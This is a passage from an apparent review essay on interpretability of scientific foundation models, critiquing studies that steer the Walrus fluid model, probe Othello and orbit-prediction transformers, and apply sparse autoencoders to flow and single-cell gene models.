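Here $u$ is the velocity, $p$ the pressure, $s$ the tracer, $\nu$ the viscosity and $D$ the rate at which the tracer diffuses. The tracer does not appear in the first equation, so it has no effect on the flow. The Reynolds number sets $\nu$, and the Schmidt number then sets $D$.

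Both groups contain the same four Reynolds numbers, paired with different Schmidt numbers. The Schmidt number cannot determine whether vortices form, so the groups must also differ in something else, most likely the starting conditions, such as the number and width of the sliding layers. If so, $\Delta$ will include differences in the layout of these layers as well as in vortices.

### Removing and creating vortices

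Subtracting the template from a flow with two prominent vortices gradually weakened them as $\alpha$ rose to 1.0, until the flow was smooth and parallel. Fear and colleagues noted that the same result could occur without any vortex concept. Walrus predicts changes, so an intervention that only pushed the predicted changes to zero would leave the simulation in its smooth starting state.

They therefore added the template to a laminar flow. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced slight disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and strengths of 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices, which freezing the flow cannot explain.

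However, a simple disturbance might produce a vortex, because shear flows are unstable at high Reynolds numbers and a ripple at the boundary can grow into a vortex unaided. The laminar flow in this test had a Reynolds number of 500,000, the highest in the set. Fear and colleagues found that flows close to forming vortices needed only a small push, while flows further away needed one so strong that it distorted the velocity and pressure fields. That pattern fits a disturbance about as well as it fits a vortex concept.

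Steering the model equally strongly along random directions would help settle the matter, but Fear and colleagues don't report this test. The removal of vortices is harder to explain as the effect of a disturbance, because a random nudge to an unstable flow should create vortices rather than remove them.

The template also had an effect that a vortex concept should not have. Pressure is low at the center of a vortex, so removing rotation should flatten the pressure field. Instead, subtracting the template from a laminar flow inverted the field, causing the opposite of the changes that adding it produced. The researchers acknowledge that a direction for "more or less vorticity" would not behave this way.

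The choice of layer may explain the inversion. After the last block, only the decoder acts on the altered activations before the prediction comes out. For a small change $\delta$, a smooth decoder responds roughly linearly:

$$\text{output}(h \pm \delta) \approx \text{output}(h) \pm J\delta$$

where $J$ is the decoder's response near $h$. The template would then work like a picture that the decoder adds to the output or subtracts from it, and a subtracted vortex picture has high pressure at its center. The full network processes the change only when the altered prediction becomes the next step's input.

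The averaged direction had a weaker effect than the template. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it produced a smaller, less well-formed vortex than the template did at 0.2. But at −0.5 the flow looked naturally laminar and the pressure did not invert. Because every patch received the same vector, the flow, not the direction, must have determined where the new vortex formed. This result is better evidence for a general rotation feature than the template's more striking pictures.

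The paper's appendix lists the settings of both main template tests among those used to build the direction. It also lists them under the opposite labels, with the vortex flow in the laminar group and the laminar flow in the vortex group. Each file contains several simulations with different starting conditions, so this may be harmless, but the tests would be more convincing on settings not used to build the direction.

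### Diffusion and speed

For diffusion, Fear and colleagues compared simulations with the same viscosity but a 50-fold difference in $D$. Adding the resulting direction blurred the boundary between light and dark tracer, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. Steering also changed the pressure and velocity fields. Adding the direction spread out the low-pressure cores and made the velocity vary more smoothly.

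For this concept, coordinated changes across all the fields are evidence against physical consistency, though the paper treats them as an encouraging sign of it. The tracer has no effect on the flow, so raising $D$ should blur the dye and leave velocity and pressure unchanged. The direction seems to smooth everything, as raising viscosity and diffusion together would, so it is not specific to the quantity that separated the groups.

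The speed direction came from one set of flows sampled twice, once with every frame and once with every second frame, which makes the flow seem to run twice as fast. Adding the direction made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex. The test flow's settings were not among those used to compute the direction. But a flow that runs twice as fast has also developed further by any given frame, so its frames may contain more rotation. The speed direction could be partly a vortex direction, and Fear and colleagues give no figure for how much the two directions overlap.

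### Moving the directions to other systems

Fear and colleagues applied the directions from shear flow to three other systems in The Well to test whether the directions keep their meaning. In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, a fluid heated from below and cooled from above starts to overturn. In the Euler simulations, compressible gases without viscosity form shock waves. The Gray–Scott system has no flow, only two chemicals that react and diffuse.

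| System | Direction added | Positive steering | Negative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | Vortex, averaged | Earlier and larger convection | Less convection |
| Convection | Vortex, with spatial layout | More convection | More convection |
| Compressible gas | Vortex, averaged | More and larger rotating features | Fewer and smaller ones |
| Compressible gas | Speed, averaged | Faster shock fronts | Slower shock fronts |
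| Chemical reaction | Vortex, averaged | Gliders became spirals | No result described |

The second row shows the effect of a disturbance. A layer of fluid heated from below is unstable, so a pattern that pushes it up in some places and down in others can start convection. Reversing the pattern swaps those places but still starts convection. So when both signs of the template increase convection, the template is probably acting as a disturbance, and other patterns of the same size might work as well. When the template's layout was kept, reversing its sign also inverted the pressure zones.

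The compressible-gas results are the strongest evidence of transfer. Adding the averaged vortex direction had the opposite effect from subtracting it, which simply disturbing the model would not readily produce. The new rotation appeared mostly along shock fronts, where Fear and colleagues would expect vortices in a real gas. Since they had added the same vector everywhere, Walrus must have determined where the rotation appeared.

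The speed direction also worked in the gas, but it created rotating features on both sides of one shock front. This would be expected if the speed and vortex directions overlap.

Transfer might also occur because Walrus uses a shared design for encoding and decoding all its systems. A vector at the last block that makes the decoder produce curls in a sheared liquid may do so as readily in a gas, even if the earlier blocks share no concept. Injecting the direction at a middle block would help separate these explanations, because half the network would still have to process it. Fear and colleagues suspect that middle-to-late layers might work similarly but left the question open.

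### Rotation, or a curled pattern

In the Gray–Scott simulation, small patches of chemical called gliders move across the grid. Adding the vortex direction turned them into spirals much like those the same equations produce at other settings. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of "rotation" or "spiralling" that is not specific to one kind of physics.

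However, the direction could represent a curled shape rather than rotation, since sheared dye and reacting chemicals both display that shape. In a fluid vortex, the material itself rotates, whereas in a chemical spiral the pattern may turn but no fluid moves. A concept of shape would still be fairly abstract.

Walrus also may not need a spiral concept to produce spirals. In some chemical systems, such as the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a broken wave front curls into a spiral on its own. Steering might only have disturbed the gliders enough to cause something similar. The Gray–Scott simulations in The Well also include spirals, so Walrus was probably trained on them and may have switched from one learned pattern to another.

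Measuring how far activations extend along the averaged direction in two specially made flows could separate motion from shape. The first flow would rotate strongly but have uniform dye, so the dye would show no curl. The second would be still, with a spiral painted in the dye. Activations should extend further in the first flow if the direction represents rotation, and further in the second if it represents the spiral pattern.

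### Pictures and missing measurements

Fear and colleagues judged all these results by eye, from pictures of single simulations. They did not measure how much rotation the steered flows contained or how closely they obeyed the equations. MacMillan and Ouellette made such checks when they rescaled GraphCast's cyclone feature.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald compared unsteered single-step Walrus predictions with the original simulations, and the errors were invisible to the eye. But splitting the flow's energy by the size of its structures revealed a systematic error, with too little energy in middle-sized structures and too much in small ones. A plausible appearance is therefore weak evidence that a steered prediction is physically right.

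Measurements would also help test whether Walrus relies on the direction in ordinary use, and not only under strong steering. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) examined this problem in language models. Steering one published feature made a model decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people or films much more often, but only when it pushed the feature beyond the range reached on natural inputs.

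Their alternative test, called installation, copies a feature's natural value from an input that shows a behavior into a matched input that does not. Let $Y(c, z)$ be the behavior on input $c$ when the feature has the value $z$. Input 1 shows the behavior and input 0 does not, and $Z_1$ and $Z_0$ are the feature's natural values on them. The share of the behavior that the feature can reproduce is then

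$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,]}{\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\,]}$$

For the published features, this share was small.

Researchers could do the same in Walrus with the total rotation as $Y$. Suppose, for illustration, that total rotation is 10 in laminar flows and 50 in matched vortex flows. If giving a laminar flow the typical vortex value along the direction raises its total rotation to 14, the direction accounts for 4/40, or 10%, of the difference. A figure near 100% would be far better evidence than a dramatic picture at high $\alpha$.

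By the tests set out earlier, Walrus's output clearly responds to the directions, sometimes in the way the concept implies. But without comparisons to random directions or natural values, the evidence that Walrus uses these directions is suggestive at best. The evidence that the vortex direction is abstract is stronger, mainly because of the gas results.

### The middle of the network

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald studied the same model without choosing a concept in advance. They trained a top-k SAE on the spatial layer of block 20, halfway through Walrus, using 112 shear-flow simulations. The SAE mapped each patch's 2,816 activations to 22,528 features, of which 32 could be active at a time.

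To find the features worth examining, they ranked them by enstrophy, the total squared rotation in the flow:

$$\mathcal{E} = \int \omega^2\,dx$$

where $\omega$ is the vorticity. Squaring means that clockwise and anticlockwise vortices add up instead of canceling. It also means that tight vortices count for a lot, since one patch with a vorticity of 4 contributes as much as 16 patches with a vorticity of 1.

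For each frame of a reference simulation, they computed the enstrophy and summed each feature's activity over the frame's 1,024 patches. The rank correlation between the two series was 0.85 for the best feature. Something related to enstrophy can therefore be recovered from the features, but enstrophy, like vorticity, is simple to calculate from the input, and they did not compare Walrus with an untrained copy.

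They then mapped where the top features were active. At frame 15, the maps for two simulations with different Reynolds numbers were very similar across all ten leading features. One feature marked the same vertical bands in both flows, and another marked the gaps between regions of high enstrophy. The similarity was gone by the later frames, when a feature could be active on one whorl but not on a similar one, and its pattern could change completely from one frame to the next. In a third simulation, whose flow looked more diffuse, even the top features had no clear pattern.

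The early agreement may come from the starting conditions. These flows all begin as parallel columns, so similar inputs could produce similar activations whether or not the features represent anything more general. Features for vortices should be clearest once the columns have rolled up, which is when the agreement disappeared.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald offer several other explanations. Walrus might smooth the flow too much, leaving less structure to represent, and it might spread the remaining structure over many weakly active features. The SAE or the choice of a single layer might also be responsible. They conclude that claims about what such models have learned should be made cautiously.

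### Why shuffling set the threshold too low

To judge which correlations were meaningful, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald shuffled the enstrophy values across frames 100 times and recalculated the correlations. They used the 99th percentile, 0.30, as their threshold.

Their main text gives the share of features above the threshold as about 10%, or roughly 2,250, while a figure caption gives 6%, or roughly 1,350. Both figures could be right if 10% refers to the features active in this simulation and 6% to the whole dictionary. But then about 40% of the dictionary would have been inactive, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both shares are well above the 1% expected by chance at such a threshold. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald take this as a sign that enstrophy cannot single out the features that matter.

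The threshold itself is also too low, because shuffling treats every frame as an independent observation. For $n$ independent frames, chance correlations have a typical spread of about

$$\text{SD} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Enstrophy changes smoothly, so each frame is nearly the same as the one before. If 100 frames contain only as much independent information as 10 separate ones, the spread of chance correlations is 0.33 rather than the 0.10 expected for 100 independent frames, and a correlation of 0.30 is ordinary. Shuffling makes that correlation look remarkable because it turns the smooth curve into a jagged one, which few features will follow by accident, whereas two smooth curves often rise or fall together for unrelated reasons.

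This flow is an extreme case. It is two-dimensional and nothing stirs it, so the equations imply that

$$\frac{d\mathcal{E}}{dt} = -2\nu\int |\nabla\omega|^2\,dx$$

The right side is never positive, so enstrophy can only fall. Rank correlation depends only on order, and ranking the frames by enstrophy puts them in order from last to first. Any feature that faded steadily during the simulation would therefore score close to 1, whatever it represented. The score of 0.85 could come from a feature that represents rotation or from one that only tracks elapsed time.

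A second ranking, apparently against the rate at which enstrophy changes, supports the same conclusion. The rate need not steadily rise or fall, so it is harder to match by accident, and the best correlation was 0.50, just above the threshold of 0.48. A better test would compare different simulations at the same frame, where a real enstrophy feature should be more active in flows with more rotation.

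### Comparing the two studies

| | Fear and colleagues | Rosenfeld and Sonnewald |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last of 40 blocks | Block 20 |
| Tool | Difference of means for a chosen contrast | SAE, with features ranked afterwards |
| Systems | Shear flow, then three others | Shear flow only |
| Predictions | Many steps, each feeding the next | One step, always from the true simulation |
| Changed the activations | Yes | No |
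| Main evidence | Pictures of steered flows | Correlations and activity maps |

One study found directions that seem to work across physical systems, and the other found features that lose their coherence within a single system. These findings do not conflict. A difference of means finds a direction for vorticity whenever the two group averages differ, even if the network spreads vorticity over many components. An SAE with a large dictionary might split the same information among dozens of features, none of which would look like a vortex feature by itself.

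Evidence from video models suggests that one direction may capture only part of a physical quantity. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* steered a model's representation of which way an object was moving and found that using one or a few probe directions had little effect. Using about 20 brought a separate probe's reading to within 12 degrees of the target, compared with 83 degrees before steering. A single vortex direction in Walrus might likewise miss much of what the model represents, though the amount of vorticity is a simpler quantity than direction of motion, which is an angle.

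Researchers could connect the two Walrus studies by calculating the vortex direction at block 20 and checking which SAE features it consists of. If a few features make up most of it and can steer the flow themselves, those features are real components of the vortex concept. A direction from the last block would not work for this comparison, because directions can change from layer to layer.

### Steering other flow models

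SAE research on fluid models began with smaller, specialized networks. *Interpreting CFD Surrogates through Sparse Autoencoders* (Hu and Liu, 2025) reported the first application of SAEs to graph-based models for computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which predict a flow at the points of an irregular mesh. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) then used SAE features to correct such a model.

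Their model predicts flow past a cylinder, which sheds vortices alternately from its two sides. Over a long run, a model like this can keep producing the right vortices but at the wrong times. A constant push is poorly suited to such an error, because a feature that follows the cycle is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. They instead looked for pairs of features that oscillate a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine, and rotated each pair:

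$$\begin{pmatrix} a' \\ b' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

The angle $\varphi$ shifts the oscillation forwards or backwards in time without changing its size. In the full method, $\varphi$ varies smoothly, and the rotation acts on a compressed description of each feature's spatial pattern.

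The target was the model's own forecast shifted by eight frames, about a third of a shedding cycle. Rotating SAE features removed 26.1% of the error, versus 16.0% for principal components and 4.1% for the network's raw activations. This favors the SAE, but only modestly. Even after steering, the typical error was 99% of the typical size of the target velocities. Hu and colleagues also chose each method's settings on the same simulation they used for scoring, and tested only one flow and one shift.

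The usual ways of steering language models failed. Multiplying features by a fitted factor more than doubled the error, holding them constant made it about six times as large, and adding a fitted offset changed nothing. Multiplication failed partly because the factor was poorly fitted, since a factor of 1 would have left the forecast unchanged. The experiment does support the idea that a model can represent the stage of a cycle as a position on a loop, which a test of single directions would miss.

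*PhysSAE* studies small networks that each solve one equation, and reports that their SAE features correlate with physical quantities at up to 0.95. Its significance test shuffles smooth fields, so it has the same weakness as the enstrophy threshold. The 0.95 correlation also came from a network whose solution was 95% wrong. The quantity was $x - 30t$, a weighted sum of the network's two inputs, so a feature could match it closely even if the network had not learned the equation.

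The paper offers its deletion experiments as causal evidence, but the layer it chose makes the results nearly automatic. Only a linear step separates that layer from the output, so deleting feature $k$ changes the prediction by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k)$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's strength, $d_k$ its direction and $W_{\text{out}}$ the final layer's weights. The bracket is constant, so the effect must appear exactly where the feature is active. A feature that correlates with a shock wave will have an effect that correlates with it too, just as Alam's physics probe had to respond to a push along its own weights.

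*PhysSAE* tested whether deleting a feature that matched a concept had a more concentrated effect than deleting similar random features that did not. By the paper's definition, a negative score favors the features that matched a concept, but the average score was negative for only two of the six equations. The paper nevertheless presents the positive scores on the other four as a success.

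## Do models learn the process behind the data, or only its regularities?

Steering Walrus produced vortices, but it did not show whether the network represents rotation or a pattern that tends to accompany it. The process-tracking test is meant to distinguish the two. However, nobody has a complete list of the causes behind fluid flows, weather or proteins, so researchers have looked for data whose generating process they know exactly. The best-known example is a board game.

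### A network that learned a board from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black for one and white for the other, on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million randomly played games of Othello. It received each game as a list of squares, with no board, colors or rules, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards. Memorizing games doesn't explain this, because a copy trained without any of the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

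They then tried to read the board from the activations, classifying each square as empty, black or white. At the best layer, a small non-linear probe misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 26.2% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not simply computing the board on its own.

Linear probes for color did much worse, because the network marks discs as "mine" or "yours", the code described earlier and reported in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). A short calculation shows why this makes color hard to read. Let $c$ be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Let $t$ be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, and let $m$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not. Then

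$$c = m \times t$$

A linear probe can add $m$ and $t$ but can't multiply them. The legal moves depend on which discs are "mine", so the network's encoding suits its task better than the usual black-and-white notation does.

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They picked an altered board $B'$, in which a single disc had changed color, and nudged the activation $h$ until the probe reported $B'$:

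$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L\big(p(h),\,B'\big)}{\partial h}$$

Here $p(h)$ is the probe's reading, $L$ measures how far that reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the edit at every later layer, because those layers also draw on activations that still encode the old board. The network's predictions shifted towards moves that are legal on the altered board.

This is good evidence that a model can track the process behind its data in a small world. The color of a disc after 30 moves depends on every capture since a player placed it, but the list of moves records no captures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without supervision, and call this considerably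 stronger evidence than earlier work provided.

### Judging a model by how it extrapolates

Even if a probe can read the board, the network might not rely on the board when it learns something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore judged models by how they extrapolate from a few examples. Their reasoning was that scientists who know the laws of a system can infer a lot from a few measurements, so a model that has learned the laws should too. They call the method an inductive bias probe, where inductive bias means a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others. It doesn't look at activations. For Othello, it works like this:

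1. Choose the state that the model is supposed to represent, in this case the board.
2. Invent a task whose answers depend only on the state, by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the model on 100 examples, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Record its answers for other games.
5. Repeat for 100 such tasks, starting from the original model each time.

If the model extrapolates from the board, two games that reach the same board by different routes should get the same answer in every task. Games that reach different boards should often get different answers. Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the answer to game $x$ after fine-tuning on task $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the board it reaches. The method has two scores:

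$$\text{respect} = P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguish} = 1 - P\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\big]$$

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. Both are necessary, because a model that gave every game the same answer would treat games that reach the same board alike but would not distinguish games that reach different boards.

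They also fine-tuned the networks on ordinary questions about the board, such as which color has more discs. These are the results for a transformer that had trained on Othello games and for an untrained one:

| Transformer | Respect | Distinguish | Which color has more discs? | Which half has more black discs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.708 | 0.843 | 75.4% | 85.5% |
| Trained on games | 0.703 | 0.624 | 95.6% | 96.5% |

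The trained transformer almost always predicted legal moves, yet it respected the board no better than the untrained one and distinguished boards less well. This is partly because it seems to group boards by the moves they allow. Its "distinguish" score was 0.458 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced a board with some wrong squares but the right set of legal moves. They conclude that the network recovers only "enough of" the board to predict moves.

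The last two columns are evidence against a harsher reading, that the transformer learned nothing useful about the board, because training on games made it much better at new questions about the board. The random labels may be an unfair test because they have no connection to individual squares. Representing the squares separately helps a network more when the answer is a sum over squares, as in counting discs.

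### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues found a more striking failure in a model trained on planetary orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the positions of the star and its planets at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It forecast orbits in new solar systems very well. At 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

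In the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of the masses, relative position and relative velocity of a planet and its star. After fine-tuning on small tasks that depended only on that state, the model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

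where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of planet and star, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. For our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples, the predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. On five samples of the predictions, the search returned five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance at all. When a simple predictor had access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law every time.

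The five formulas came from random subsets of one fine-tuned network's predictions, so they don't mean that the network contained five laws. If the predictions follow no simple formula, a search can easily return a different bad fit each time.

Part of the task was also impossible to solve from the orbits alone. By Newton's law, a planet's acceleration is $F/m_1 = G\,m_2/r^2$, so a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path and can't be worked out from it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The results were nearly as bad, although the force in the formula, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, did decrease with distance.

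A smaller experiment raises a doubt about the method itself. Three language models of the time (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given an orbit with 10 force values and asked to fill in the rest, without being told that the numbers were forces. Their results were mostly poor, although they had certainly encountered Newton's law in training. A model can therefore fail to apply a law it has learned when it extrapolates.

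### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit model had learned about forces and that fine-tuning destroyed the evidence. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network frozen and fitted a linear probe for force to its activations. They tested every method on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data:

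| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning changed the middle and later layers most. The neurons it altered most became less correlated with a planet's speed and distance, but not with mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, whereas the original training data covered a wide range. With so little variety, a network could reduce its error without using the general relationship.

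This is a serious objection to using fine-tuning as a measurement. But a linear probe shows only that force can be recovered from the network's activations, not that the network computes force to make its forecasts. An average error of 24.5% is large for a law of physics, and the researchers chose the layer by its score on the same 50 test sets, so the result is somewhat optimistic.

They also derived a bound on how badly a linear probe can do:

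$$\text{probe error} \;\le\; C_1\,\epsilon \;+\; C_2\,K^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x) \;+\; O(\Delta t^4)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the network's forecasting error, $K$ measures how non-linear the physical quantity is, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the spread of the inputs, $\Delta t$ is the time step, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. They present the bound as a reason to trust the probe. The bound also limits what a successful probe can prove, because when it is small, any accurate forecaster will pass, however it makes its forecasts.

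Their experiments on fluids have a similar problem. For a simulated layer of turbulent gas, the probe led to the formula $E \approx 1.48P$ for internal energy, close to the true $1.5P$. But the pressure $P$ was one of the network's inputs, so the formula only multiplies an input by a constant. A linear probe on the raw input did badly, with a correlation of 0.32. This was probably because it had to fit a separate weight for every grid point, while the probe on the activations used the same weights everywhere.

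The supernova simulations are more useful evidence about fine-tuning. The networks forecast the simulations badly, and the frozen probe gave correlations of only about 0.2 or less. Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 by teaching the network the answer. So fine-tuning can make a model appear to have learned more physics than it has, as well as less.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

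Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, offer another explanation, in which a network can learn a real description of orbits that is not Newton's. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses without explaining what causes them. A forecaster could work in the same way by fitting an ellipse to all the past positions and continuing the curve. A Newtonian forecaster needs only the last two positions:

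$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + a\,\Delta t^2, \qquad a = -\frac{GM\,r_t}{\lVert r_t\rVert^3}$$

The first two terms extend the planet's path in a straight line, and the acceleration $a$, caused by the star's gravity, bends it. Here $r_t$ is the planet's position relative to the star and $M$ is the star's mass.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simplified orbits, with one planet and a single star mass, and varied how many past positions the network could use. They also gave it positions as continuous numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They then used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the probe explains:

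| Quantity | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | $R^2 \approx 0.999$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
| Ellipse | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ | $R^2 \approx 0.998$ |

The network given the short history represented forces almost perfectly, and the one given the long history represented ellipses. The long history gave better forecasts. The researchers attribute this to noise, which affects a calculation from two positions more than it affects a fit to many.

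Arithmetic suggests that the original orbit model had the same incentive. Vafa and colleagues rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. With weekly steps, the Sun's gravity bends the Earth's path by about one bin per step, and Neptune's path by about a thousandth of a bin. A few recent positions therefore give very little information about force, but an ellipse fitted to hundreds of positions averages out the rounding. The network also had to learn which bins were neighbors, since it started with an unrelated vector for each. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only partly, with an $R^2$ of 0.86 between the bins' vectors and their true positions.

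The two replies draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. Internò and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.91 as a sign that the network has learned about force. That correlation corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.83, which is below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found in a network they classify as Keplerian. The results don't contradict each other, because the force can be calculated from an orbit's ellipse and the planet's current position, so a probe for force can partly succeed on a network that forecasts with ellipses.

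Giving a planet a sudden push halfway through its orbit would help distinguish a network that fits an ellipse to the planet's whole history from a Newtonian network that predicts the next position from the last two. The fitted ellipse would be wrong after the push, while the Newtonian forecast would recover within a couple of steps. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a Newtonian network would cope with situations so far from its training data.

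### Genes that rise and fall together

Biologists know some of the causal links between genes because they can turn down one gene and measure how the others respond. Genes called transcription factors control how active other genes are. Suppose transcription factor A switches on genes B and C. The activity of B and C will then rise and fall together across cells, which biologists call co-expression, although neither affects the other. A model trained to predict C from the rest of the cell can do well by learning that C accompanies B. Only an experiment that turns down B and leaves A alone would show whether the model wrongly treats B as a cause of C.

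Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models, each trained on gene activity in about 30 million single cells. Geneformer receives a list of genes ranked by activity, scGPT receives the activity values, and both learn by predicting genes from their context.

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained an SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which gave 82,525 and 24,527 features respectively. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they overlapped more than chance would predict with any entry in five biological databases. Depending on the model and layer, 29–59% of features matched at least one entry, such as DNA replication or cell division. He reports no comparison with an untrained copy of either model, so it is unclear how many of the matches come from training.

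Geneformer does seem to use some of these features. Kendiukhov deleted 50 of them at layer 11, one at a time, and measured how the predictions changed. The typical feature affected genes from its matched category 2.36 times as much as other genes. In scGPT the ratio was 0.98, or almost no difference, but he ran that test with the same placeholder value for every gene.

To test for regulation, he compared Geneformer's features in unaltered cells with those in cells where other researchers had turned down one gene at a time. Turning down the gene changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes. For the 48 transcription factors among these genes, he checked whether the features that changed matched the factor's known targets. They did for only 3 of the 48 (6.2%).

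Kendiukhov repeated the test with an SAE trained on cells from several tissues and found 5 factors out of 48, or 10.4%. None of the original three was among the five. If he used the common 5% cutoff for significance, chance alone would produce about two matches, so neither result is clearly better than chance.

He concludes that the limit lies in Geneformer and not in the SAE. That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it, because:

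- The database of known targets lists only a fraction of the real ones.
- He had only 20 cells for each gene.
- He does not report whether the known targets changed in those cells in the first place. If they did not, no feature could have reflected the change.

Other evidence doesn't depend on SAEs. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which single-cell foundation models predicted cells' responses to such perturbations no better than simpler methods did. In earlier work, Kendiukhov found that simple calculations on individual genes identified regulatory links better than the models' attention weights did. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that the models have learned mostly co-expression. Kendiukhov suggests training them to predict the effects of perturbations, which would reward them for distinguishing causal relationships from co-expression.

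*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* applied SAEs to scGPT, Geneformer and scFoundation and found features for technical signals as well as biological ones. Intervening on the features reduced unwanted technical effects in the models' output while preserving the main biological signal. A feature for a technical effect does track part of the process that generated the data, but that part is the laboratory's measurement procedure, not the cell.

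### Interpreting the model and interpreting the world

Posner and colleagues conclude from the orbit and single-cell studies that interpretability research can find an explanation only if the model learned one in training, because it examines the model and not the world. Ordinary training rewards accurate predictions and does little to control how the network organizes what it learns. Researchers would therefore have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

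They illustrate the gap between prediction and explanation with a flagpole and its shadow. Given the angle of the sun, one can calculate either the pole's height or the shadow's length from the other, but the height explains the length and not the reverse. Similarly, an ellipse or a force can help predict an orbit, but the force explains why the orbit is an ellipse.

The experiments on planets support part of their argument. A design choice, the number of past positions given to a network, determined whether it represented forces or ellipses, and the network that represented ellipses made better forecasts. This counts somewhat against the "no miracles" argument, according to which a network's internal structure should get closer to the world's as its predictions improve.

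Othello is evidence that models can learn the process. A network trained only to predict moves formed an internal representation of the board. One plausible reason for the difference is that a planet's next position can be predicted from a smooth curve, the ellipse. Legal moves in Othello depend on the exact position of the discs, so a network that ignores captures will make mistakes. On this view, a network trained to predict learns the process only when no easier description predicts as well.

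A defender of concept formation can also reply that a concept doesn't have to be a law. People recognized fevers for thousands of years without knowing about infections, and storms without any theory of the atmosphere. These concepts were real because they picked out things that recur and helped people decide what to expect. The size and shape of an ellipse are concepts in the same sense, and astronomers still use them. A feature for cell division likewise picks out genes that work together, even if it doesn't represent which gene controls which.

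Posner and colleagues could accept much of this. They define a mechanism as a set of entities and the activities that change them, a definition that covers biochemical pathways as well as laws of physics. They also allow that some fields may have no general laws. But they require that an explanation be reusable when conditions change.

The folk-concept reply is weakest when someone wants to intervene. A doctor who knows only about fever might cool the patient and leave the infection untreated. A biologist who thinks a co-expression feature shows which genes regulate which might turn down gene B to reduce gene C, and find that C doesn't change because gene A controls both.

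## Do different models form the same concepts?

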